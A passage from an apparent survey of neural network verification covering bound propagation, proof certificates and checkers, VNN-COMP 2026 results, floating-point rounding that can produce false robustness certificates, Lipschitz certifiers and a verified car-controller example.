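for any α from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the graph, and the graph never rises above it because ReLU is convex. The lower bound holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. If l is at least 0, no approximation is necessary, since ReLU(z) = z.

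In Desmartin and colleagues' network, z₁ is never negative, so ReLU(z₁) = z₁. The other neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (z₂ + 1) − z₁ = (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

This is the true maximum. The bound is tighter than the one from intervals because substituting all the way back to the inputs before putting in any numbers lets x₂ cancel.

The same thing happens with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1]. Both neurons equal x, and x − x = 0. But on [−1, 1] neither neuron is always active, and the best upper bound on the difference is

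(x + 1)/2 − αx.

With α = ½ this is ½ for every x, and any other α gives a larger maximum. The range is now [−½, ½], half as wide as the interval result but still not 0. In a large network each such neuron has its own α, and a variant called α-CROWN searches for good values by gradient ascent.

### Splitting into cases

Splitting [−1, 1] at 0 solves the problem, because both neurons equal x for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x ≤ 0, so their difference is 0 in each half. A verifier that keeps splitting until every ReLU is either active or inactive in each case is complete for ReLU networks, provided it solves the remaining linear problems exactly.

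Practical tools use branch and bound. They compute affine bounds first, split the problem into two cases only if those bounds don't settle the question, and then compute new bounds for each case. Many cases need no further splitting, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

### What convex bounds cannot do

Better bounds for each neuron would not remove the need to split. For z from −1 to 1, the smallest convex region that contains the points (z, ReLU(z)) is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which includes both (0, 0) and (0, ½). Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region must therefore allow one neuron to be ½ and the other to be 0 at x = 0, so it cannot prove an upper bound below ½ for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

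Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They computed the best bounds that the triangles permit for a range of trained networks. Even these bounds failed to prove many properties that a search for counterexamples also failed to disprove.

Using a different network for the same function sometimes avoids the barrier. For example, a network that always returns 0 can replace ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). But Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that every ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers has some box of inputs on which even the triangles give too wide a range. In Bollig's network from the first section, with both inputs between 0 and 1, intervals give an upper limit of 2 and triangles give 1.5, while the maximum is 1. Splitting once, on whether x₁ is larger than x₂, lowers the upper limit to 1.

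Interval propagation has stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true specification about those points that interval propagation cannot prove. They had shown in 2020, however, that for every continuous function on a box and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that tolerance. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for tight interval bounds, so researchers often include the computed bounds in the training loss.

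### An untrusted solver and a trusted checker

Finding a proof with affine bounds can take a long search, but checking one is quick. In the example on [−1, 1], a solver might try many values of α. The checker needs only the final value, ½, which it confirms is between 0 and 1 before repeating one calculation. If a bug in the solver had produced α = 0.9, the checker would have computed the weaker bound 0.9 and rejected the claim that the output stays below 0.6. A solver bug can therefore waste time but cannot make the checker accept a false claim, just as a bug in a proof assistant's automation cannot make its kernel accept an invalid proof.

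The value of α is a very small certificate, meaning data from an untrusted solver that lets a trusted checker confirm a claim. The theorem that TorchLean needs about its checker has the form

checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true implies that G satisfies Φ,

where G is the network, Φ the property and C the certificate. A certificate from a CROWN solver contains the range of each neuron's input, the affine bounds, the values of α and, if the solver has split cases, a record of which neurons are active. The checker recomputes each step in Lean and accepts only if the results agree.

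George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 properties of networks that read MNIST digits.

| Method | Run or checked in Lean | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| CROWN | yes | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| CROWN with α | yes | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| External α-CROWN solver | no | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |

The external solver took 7.7 seconds on a graphics processor and again proved 13 properties. Those results would count as checked only after Lean replayed the bounds. None of these methods splits the problem into cases, so a property they fail to prove may be true or false.

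Even the checked results are weaker than ordinary Lean theorems. A Lean program recomputed the bounds, but it used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic its kernel cannot verify. George and colleagues also claim soundness proofs for the interval and affine rules only "where available".

Another experiment used a classifier that recognises digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust when each of the 64 inputs could change by up to 0.02. Checking took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image. But this classifier is linear, with no ReLUs, so affine bounds on the difference between two scores are exact. The experiment therefore tests the checker more than the bounds.

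TorchLean can also bound a network's derivatives, which matters for networks that approximate the solution of a differential equation. Lean's slowness limited a third experiment, on a neural controller. One stage of training, which looks for counterexamples and adjusts the networks to remove them, took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic.

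### Certificates for Marabou

The verifier Marabou combines linear constraints with case splits. Its certificates use the Farkas lemma, by which any set of linear equations and bounds that has no solution has a weighted combination that is an obvious contradiction.

Take Desmartin and colleagues' network again, and ask whether y can reach 1.5. Intervals cannot exclude this, because they allow values up to 2. Split on the second neuron. If it is inactive, then y = −ReLU(z₁), which is never positive. If it is active, the network satisfies three equations:

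2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0

x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0

2z₂ − z₁ − y = 0

Multiplying them by −1, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives

x₂ − 4x₁ − y = 0.

But x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at least 0 and y is assumed to be at least 1.5, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0. The certificate for this case is the list (−1, 2, 1). The solver has to find these numbers, while the checker only has to multiply, add and check the sign.

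*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the corresponding test for proving that constraints of the form Ax ≤ b have no solution. The certificate is a list of weights λ, and the checker confirms that no weight is negative, that λᵀA = 0 and that λᵀb < 0. Any solution x would then give 0 = λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible.

A full Marabou certificate is a tree in which each branching point is a case split and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. The tree can also contain lemmas that use a bound on one side of a ReLU to derive a bound on the other. For example, if z₂ is at most 0, then so is ReLU(z₂). The checker must confirm that every split covers both states of the neuron, that every lemma follows from the constraints, and that every leaf gives a contradiction.

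The first checker for these trees was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one with exact arithmetic in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a prover, and proved there that a valid list of multipliers rules out every solution. They did not need to prove the converse, that such a list exists whenever there is no solution, because a missing list can only make the checker reject a true claim. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The certification covers the core of the program. Desmartin and colleagues also proved some properties of the case splits and lemmas but left a proof of the whole checker for later. In their tests, the new checker was slower than the C++ version, as expected.

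Certificates can also become very large, because the tree copies the solver's search. One claim may have many proofs, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making them smaller. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes splitting the proof into one part showing that a smaller, simplified network meets the specification and another showing that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original.

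### Proving a verifier's rules correct

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers are complicated programs built for speed, and that proving them correct is usually infeasible. Certificates avoid the need for such a proof, but they require a check for every answer.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks only the mathematical rules a verifier applies. A user writes these rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound either proves automatically that each rule is sound or finds a mistake. The rules of DeepPoly, a verifier with affine bounds much like CROWN's, take 20 lines.

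Proving a rule sound is difficult because it must be sound for every network. Even one network with 10,000 neurons could have about 100 million connections, far too many for an automatic solver to handle as separate unknowns. ProveSound therefore represents only the neurons involved in one application of a rule, using symbols in place of their values and weights. If the rule is sound for these symbols, it is sound wherever it applies in a network. This lets Singh and colleagues cover networks with any number of layers and millions of weights in each layer. Their proofs are about the rules, so a programmer can still make mistakes when turning the rules into fast code.

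A sound rule can also be imprecise. The ReLU rule in Singh and colleagues' version of DeepPoly treats a neuron as active only if its lower limit is greater than 0. For x in [0, 1], the lower limit is exactly 0, so the rule bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and x. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), this gives [−1, 1], the same range as plain interval arithmetic. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would give the exact answer, 0, but both versions can be proved sound.

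### Networks inside Isabelle

*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) provides a library for the proof assistant Isabelle that defines feed-forward networks in several ways. One definition treats a network as a graph of neurons. Two others treat it as a sequence of layers. The first of these uses lists, which suit calculations on a particular network, and the second uses matrices, which suit general theorems. Brucker and Stell prove that the two layer models are equivalent, so a user can calculate with lists and reason with matrices.

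The library can import networks trained with TensorFlow.js, a version of TensorFlow for web programs. It copies the weights from the exported file into an Isabelle definition, so a theorem about that definition applies to those exact weights. It also formalizes Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a network can magnify a change in its input. The worked examples are small, including a compass and a classifier for lines.

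### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on the same problems. The main part of the competition, in July 2026, had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines affine bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

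Results on the aircraft collision networks show how much the methods in this section differ in strength. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and there were 139 true properties to prove.

| Tool | Method | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | affine bounds, no splitting | 54 |
| Agate | intervals, splitting the input region | 85 |
| α,β-CROWN | affine bounds, splitting | 139 |

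Splitting the input region works here because there are only five inputs, but it would be hopeless for an image with thousands.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, which ranged from letting one pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change. Vision transformers were much harder, although the two in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties for them, with each colour value allowed to change by 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. But the test's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers in other tests.

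The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, which is harder to enclose between affine functions than ReLU. The tests were also harder for the transformers, because the designers had filtered out properties that simple bounds could prove, and tools had only 100 seconds for each of the others, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16. Both transformers were simplified versions that classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The language models in the section on generated code are also transformers, with up to 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGG-16.

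Including bounds in the training loss makes a network easier to verify, but the results are still modest. One network trained this way correctly labelled 85.4% of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's labels for 60.3% of the images were correct and robust to changes of 2/255. It ran out of time on another 14.3%.

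Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes its counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN did so once. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, sometimes reports a property as proved without a sound argument, according to its own description. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition accepts a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring proofs for such claims.

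## Rounding and the network that is actually run

Bollig's small network from the first section computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

and a few steps of algebra proved that the result is always the larger of the two inputs. But a computer using 32-bit numbers returns 0 for the input (1, −16,777,216), where the larger number is 1. The proof is correct, but it is about real numbers. The computer works with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of bits, so it has to round most results.

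### Losing a 1

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. There are 2²³ such numbers from each power of two up to the next, so the gaps between them double at every power of two. Between 2²³ and 2²⁴ the gap is 1. Above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, the gap is 2, so the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. That value is halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the usual rule rounds ties to the number whose last bit is 0, which here is 2²⁴.

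The first neuron of Bollig's network should compute 1 + 2²⁴, but the result rounds to 2²⁴. The output layer then subtracts 2²⁴, which leaves 0 instead of 1.

For the same reason, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. One example is adding 1, 1 and 2²⁴, then subtracting 2²⁴.

- If the two 1s come first, their sum is 2, the next sum is 2²⁴ + 2, and the result is 2.
- If 2²⁴ comes first, adding 1 gives 2²⁴, adding 1 again gives 2²⁴, and the result is 0.

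Each addition is as accurate as the format allows, with an error of at most one part in 2²⁴. The final subtraction removes the large number but leaves the rounding error. With 64-bit numbers both orders give 2, but the two orders disagree again when the large number is 2⁵³.

### Why the order changes

A neuron that reads a 28 × 28 image adds up 784 products. A graphics processor divides such a sum among many small processors and combines their partial sums. Suppose two processors share the numbers 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. If one takes both 1s, the total is 2. If each takes a 1 and one of the large numbers, the first partial sum rounds to 2²⁴, the second is 1 − 2²⁴, and the total is 1.

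How a sum is divided into partial sums depends on factors outside the network's description. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list the hardware, its memory size, the software libraries and their optimisations, and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Some parallel routines can also add their partial sums in a different order each time, so two runs of the same program on the same machine may give different results.

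The disagreement is usually tiny. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book with accompanying code, compares two compilers on the same training run with the same starting weights. After one step on MNIST digits, the losses of a simple network agreed to within about 0.0000002. For a network that also averages over about 100,000 numbers at a time, the losses agreed only to within about 0.0001, because the compilers added those numbers in different orders.

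### The ideal output and the computed one

A verifier can bound either the ideal output, which exact arithmetic would give, or the output that a particular computer will compute. Most verifiers aim to bound the ideal output. During bound propagation, many round lower limits down and upper limits up so that the range always contains the ideal output, but this accounts only for the verifier's own rounding.

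Suppose such a verifier adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in that order. No step needs rounding, so its range is the single number 2²⁴ + 2, which is the exact sum. A program that starts with 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 and returns 2²⁴, which is outside the range. Using exact fractions in the verifier wouldn't help, because they would give the same range.

If the verifier is given the program's order of addition, number format and rounding rule, it can follow the same steps, and its range then contains the computed output too. Otherwise it has to allow for the orders that give the lowest and highest results, which are hard to find. Adding from the largest number to the smallest gave the lowest result in the example above, but with 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 it gives the higher result, 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is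 NP-hard in general.

According to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Jia and Rinard first showed in 2021 that rounding can lead to false certificates, in which a verifier declares an input robust although the network labels a nearby input differently. They exploited this by looking for inputs at almost exactly the permitted distance from a point where the label changes, so that a tiny rounding error was enough to produce a false certificate.

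Szász and colleagues built networks that use rounding errors to detect how many bits the computer uses per number or the order in which it adds numbers. The networks then change their behaviour accordingly, whatever the input. One network labelled 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another.

Szász and colleagues gave four of these networks to eight verifiers, in ten configurations. All ten missed the network that reacts to the number of bits when it was set to misbehave at a precision other than the verifier's own. Of the three networks that react to the order of operations, all ten caught the easiest and missed the hardest. Four caught the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, so that failure concerns an order that is possible but was not observed.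 All four attacks require someone to tamper with the weights, so they provide little evidence of how often rounding misleads a verifier on an honestly trained network. They do matter to anyone who downloads weights from a stranger and relies on a verifier to vet them.

### Errors that no order can exceed

Some guarantees hold despite rounding and need no analysis, because comparing two numbers and keeping one of them involves no rounding. The output of the drone controller from the section on output layers had to stay between 0.181 and 0.193. If the controller's last step replaces any value below a lower limit with that limit, and any value above an upper limit with that limit, the output stays between the two regardless of the number format or the order of the preceding arithmetic. The limits must be floating-point numbers inside the permitted range, and the program must handle "not a number"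 separately.

For sums there is a classical error bound that holds for every order. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions however one arranges them, and each has a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Unless a number becomes too large for the format, the computed sum differs from the ideal one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, this bound is about 3 · 2⁻²⁴ · 2²⁵ = 6. The ideal sum is 2, so the bound gives a range from about −4 to 8, which contains all three results above.

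Applying such bounds layer after layer can give a final bound that is correct but too loose to be useful. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* uses this method on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and proves that rounding changes the output scores by at most 5,100. The largest measured change was 0.000016.

A rough calculation shows where a number like 5,100 comes from. The proof assumes only that no weight is larger than 0.6 in size. If the 784 inputs are at most 1, a neuron in the first layer can reach 784 · 0.6 ≈ 470, one in the second can reach 512 · 0.6 · 470 ≈ 144,000, and an output score can reach about 44 million. Computing that score involves successive sums of 784, 512 and 512 terms, so the relative error can be about 1,808 · 2⁻²⁴, or one part in 9,000. For a score of 44 million, that is an error of nearly 5,000. In a real network, positive and negative weights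 largely cancel, so the scores stay far below 44 million.

### Several kinds of number in TorchLean

Proving anything about rounding in a proof assistant requires a definition of rounding there, which Lean's built-in floating-point numbers don't provide. Lean's kernel checks a proof by unfolding definitions, but George and colleagues call the built-in operations "opaque to the kernel" because they have no definition inside the logic and are only names for processor instructions. The kernel therefore cannot work out that 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 in these numbers, and it cannot prove anything about their rounding without extra assumptions.

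TorchLean therefore lets the same network run on several kinds of number.

| Numbers | Main use | Can Lean prove things about them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | theorems about the ideal network | yes |
| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | bounds on rounding errors | yes |
| A bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers | running the network with defined rounding | yes, for the core operations |
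| Lean's built-in floating-point numbers | running the network fast | only with extra assumptions |

For the core arithmetic operations, TorchLean proves that the bit-by-bit result equals the exact result after rounding, as long as all values stay finite. A bound proved with rounded real numbers then also holds for the bit-by-bit computation. That the processor matches this bit-by-bit model is still an assumption, which can be tested but has not been proved in Lean. On a graphics processor, the assumption has to include the order of additions.

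The model is slow. The neural controller in the previous section took 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python. Those times are for two complete systems, so the difference may not come from addition alone. Still, the model suits small examples and checks of single steps, and is too slow for training a large network.

### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-based certification avoids following the network's arithmetic for each new region. It relies on the rule used earlier to find a safe distance for a classifier. If the top score leads another by m at the input x, and this lead changes by at most L per unit of distance, the other label cannot overtake it within a distance ε of x if

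m > L · ε.

Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, but a larger valid value is easy to compute. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and biases cancel when one compares two inputs, so the layers before the last can together stretch a distance by at most the product of their matrices' norms. The lead is the difference between two scores, so the relevant weights in the last layer are the difference between two rows of its matrix. If the earlier norms are 2 and 1.5 and this difference has length 1, then L = 2 · 1.5 · 1 = 3 is valid.

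The norms must not come out too small. The usual method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose many times, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. No vector stretches by more than the norm, so this method approaches the norm from below and gives an unsafe L. Gram iteration approaches it from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm. Replacing a matrix M by MᵀM squares its norm, so one can compute the same quantity for MᵀM and take a square root, then repeat. Take the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, whose norm is 2. The successive bounds are

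√5 ≈ 2.24, then 17^(1/4) ≈ 2.03, then 257^(1/8) ≈ 2.001.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) presented *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* at the CAV conference. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code never certifies a non-robust output, taking a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot make L too small. After computing L, it takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network.

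Tobler and colleagues also found errors in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. One error made L far too small for networks with certain small weights. On an MNIST network that Tobler and colleagues had altered to trigger this error, the certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly labelled and robust at a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it certified as robust, they found another image within that distance with a different label. A second error made the certifier approve any output whose scores were all equal, even though the slightest change could decide the label.

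The new certifier works for plain ReLU networks without biases, and it gives useful results only if training has kept L small. Computing L with exact fractions is also slow, and took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that their specification describes a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

### Adding the rounding error

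L has to hold for all inputs, so it is usually larger than necessary around any particular one. Murray tested whether this excess absorbs the rounding in the three networks from the 2025 paper, and found false certificates for each of them. But the distances involved were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to be of practical interest. A search around ordinary test images, at distances between 0.141 and 0.3, found no false certificates.

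Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers cancel near the end of the network, much as 2²⁴ does in the sums above. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly. The verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but Murray found a nearby image with a different label for 24 of these. The altered CIFAR-10 network had 370 such images, 7.9% of those approved.

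Increasing L to allow for rounding does not solve the problem. For example, the function x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ returns x in exact arithmetic, so L = 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 0 for x = 1 and 2 for the next number above 1, which is only 2⁻²³ larger. The output changes 2²⁴ times as much as the input, so L would have to be about 17 million, which is too large to certify anything.

Murray instead keeps the ideal network's L and accounts for rounding separately. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input x′ within ε of x.

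1. The computed lead at x′ is at least the ideal lead at x′ minus E₂.
2. The ideal lead at x′ is at least the ideal lead at x minus L · ε.
3. The ideal lead at x is at least the computed lead at x minus E₁.

The label therefore stays the same if the computed lead at x is greater than L · ε + E₁ + E₂. If the lead is 0.6, L = 3 and ε = 0.19, the lead exceeds L · ε by 0.03. The certifier then approves the input if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.01, but not if they are both 0.02.

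The certifier bounds rounding errors layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's norm and adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of its numbers. Because norms account for cancellation between weights, these bounds are far smaller than bounds based on the largest possible value of each neuron. They also hold for any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof covers only one. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

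If a slower check is acceptable, one can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones. This often gives smaller error bounds. The table shows the share of test images that each method certifies, whether or not their labels are correct.

| Data | Distance ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
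|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses so much because its images contain more numbers and the permitted change, ε, is smaller. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while L · ε grows only with ε. A network with the same hidden layers that classifies handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points.

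The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified nothing for the altered networks. It is also much faster to prepare, because Murray computes the norms in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, with AI tools writing much of the proof under supervision, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory doesn't yet cover activation functions that round, such as the sigmoid, or processors that depart from the standard rules. With 16-bit numbers, which many networks use to save time and memory, the check certifies nothing because the error bounds become too large.

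Murray compares the certifier with ERAN, an older collection of verifiers that also allows for rounding in the network. In its 32-bit mode, ERAN verified only 0.02% of the Fashion MNIST images as correct and robust, compared with 78.47% for Murray's basic check, even though ERAN had a smaller region of inputs to cover. Murray calls ERAN sound for floating-point networks, but Szász and colleagues disagree because all four of the ERAN methods they tested missed the hardest of their networks.

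### Finite precision and continuity

The mathematical limits in earlier sections concerned real numbers. Some of them disappear in a 32-bit format because it has at most 2³² different values. A program can decide whether two stored numbers are equal, which no program can do for all exact real numbers. However, whether the stored numbers are equal may not be what one wanted to know. In the opening example, the computer correctly finds that the network's output, 0, is different from 1, although the two expressions are equal in algebra.

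The connectedness argument also fails in finite precision. As with prompts, every function on 32-bit numbers is continuous in the technical sense, even one that returns lists of different lengths. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function of inputs between −1 and 1, however many jumps it has, some floating-point network computes exactly the function's values rounded to floating-point numbers. Interval propagation on that network also gives the exact smallest and largest output for every box of inputs. With real numbers, such exact bounds are impossible even for a network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

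The theorem holds because there are only finitely many inputs to get right. It holds even for networks without an activation function. With real numbers, such a network is a single affine map, but rounding makes it nonlinear. For example, x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ uses only addition, but with rounding its value jumps from 0 to 2 just above x = 1.

Hwang and colleagues report that the best ordinary networks label over 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best provably robust ones reach less than 63%. Despite this gap, the theorem shows that easily verified networks can represent good classifiers. For any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a network that gives the same labels and that interval propagation can prove robust. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network. It also assumes that each neuron adds its inputs in a fixed order, so the network might compute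 something else on a processor that adds them in a different order.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a network of reasonable size, and a counting argument shows that it couldn't for every function. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1, so a function that gives each of them one of two labels takes about 2.1 billion bits to specify in general. A network has to store this information in its parameters. If each parameter has 32 bits, some of these functions need tens of millions of parameters, even though they take only one input.

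The practical consequence of connectedness also holds with rounded numbers, in that a classifier that uses more than one label still cannot be robust at every input. Any two images with different labels can be joined by a long but finite chain of images, each made from the previous one by moving one pixel to the next number in the format. Because the labels at the two ends differ, at some step the smallest possible change to one pixel changes the label. Rounding does not help training either, because a loss that is flat on both sides of a jump is still flat there when the weights are 32-bit numbers.

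In principle, a finite set of inputs makes every property decidable, since a program can run the network on all of them. At a million runs per second, this takes about 36 minutes for one input between −1 and 1, and more than 140,000 years for two. Restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't make this practical for images. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can stay the same or change by one brightness level in either direction, there are 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images to check.

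Programs can analyse the bits instead of trying every input, but the problem stays hard, as the result on quantised networks in an earlier section suggests. Murray describes a recent attempt by Manino and colleagues, which translates networks into C code and runs general program verifiers on it. Their largest test network has 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solved few of the problems.

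## From a proof about a network to a claim about the world

A solver proves facts about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. People usually want to know something about the world, such as whether a car will stay on the road. To connect the two, someone has to model the network's surroundings and prove something about that model as well.

### A car in a crosswind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classic problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At regular intervals a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, with some error, and a controller then changes the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues replace Boyer, Green and Moore's hand-written controller with a neural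 network that receives the current and previous sensor readings.

Let w be the wind speed, p the car's position, v its sideways velocity and s the latest reading. One time step changes them to

w′ = w + d

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′

v′ = v + c(s′, s)

where d is the change in the wind, e′ is the new sensor error and c is the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, an earlier paper with the same example, make the road 6 metres wide, so the car is on it as long as p is between −3 and 3. The claim is that the car never leaves the road, under two assumptions:

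- The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step.
- Every reading is within 0.25 of the true position.

The proof needs only one fact about the network:

if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

### The induction

Daggitt and colleagues prove the claim by induction on the number of steps. One way to do the induction is to show that p + v + w, the car's position after the next step if the wind doesn't change, always stays between −2 and 2.

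1. Suppose that the car is on the road and that |p + v + w| < 2.
2. The new position p′ is (p + v + w) + d. The wind changes by at most 1, so |p′| < 3 and the car is still on the road. The new reading s′ is then less than 3.25 in size.
3. Both readings are in the range that the network property covers. The network's output is therefore s − 2s′ + r for some number r with |r| < 1.25.
4. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new value of the quantity is p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + s − 2s′ + r. Each reading is a position plus an error, so the positions cancel and e − 2e′ + r remains. Its size is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2, and the argument can start again at step 1.

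If the car starts in the centre and the wind, velocity and reading are all initially 0, the quantity starts at 0. The car then stays on the road for any number of steps.

An earlier section described a proof that no program can decide, for every network that runs repeatedly, whether the network ever reaches a given region. The induction avoids this limit because someone found a suitable quantity for this particular car. According to Daggitt and colleagues, automatic tools that follow a network and its surroundings together rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

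The induction also works for any controller with the stated property. In the language of dependent types, the induction is a function that takes a controller and a proof that the controller has the property, and returns a proof that the car stays on the road. After retraining, only the solver has to run again.

The formula c = s − 2s′ has the property with r = 0, so this car doesn't need a network. The example is useful because it is small enough to show every part of the method.

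### What the model leaves out

The proof leaves no spare margin. If the sensor could be off by 0.3, the bound in step 4 would be 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.25 = 2.15, and the induction would fail.

The assumption about the wind also allows winds that no real car could handle, because it limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it gets. If the wind speed rises by 1 at each of 1,000 steps, it reaches 1,000. Since p stays within 3 of 0 and p + v + w within 2, the car's sideways velocity must then be within 5 of −1,000. The theorem is still true because the model puts no limit on steering. Limiting the wind speed would also limit the velocity, but someone has to notice that the assumption lacks this limit.

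The model is crude in other ways. Time advances in discrete steps, although Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would describe the car better. The wind carries the car along at the wind's own speed, and the model leaves out tyres, ice and broken sensors.

### One specification for several tools

Vehicle is a language for writing down what a network has to do. In outline, the specification for the car contains these lines:

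```
@network controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The first declares a network with two inputs and one output, and the second states the property, using two conditions defined elsewhere in the file. Vehicle translates the property into a loss function for training, using the differentiable logics from an earlier section, and into queries for the solver Marabou. It also exports the property to four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Without such a language, people write the property separately for each kind of tool and have only their own judgement to check that the versions agree.

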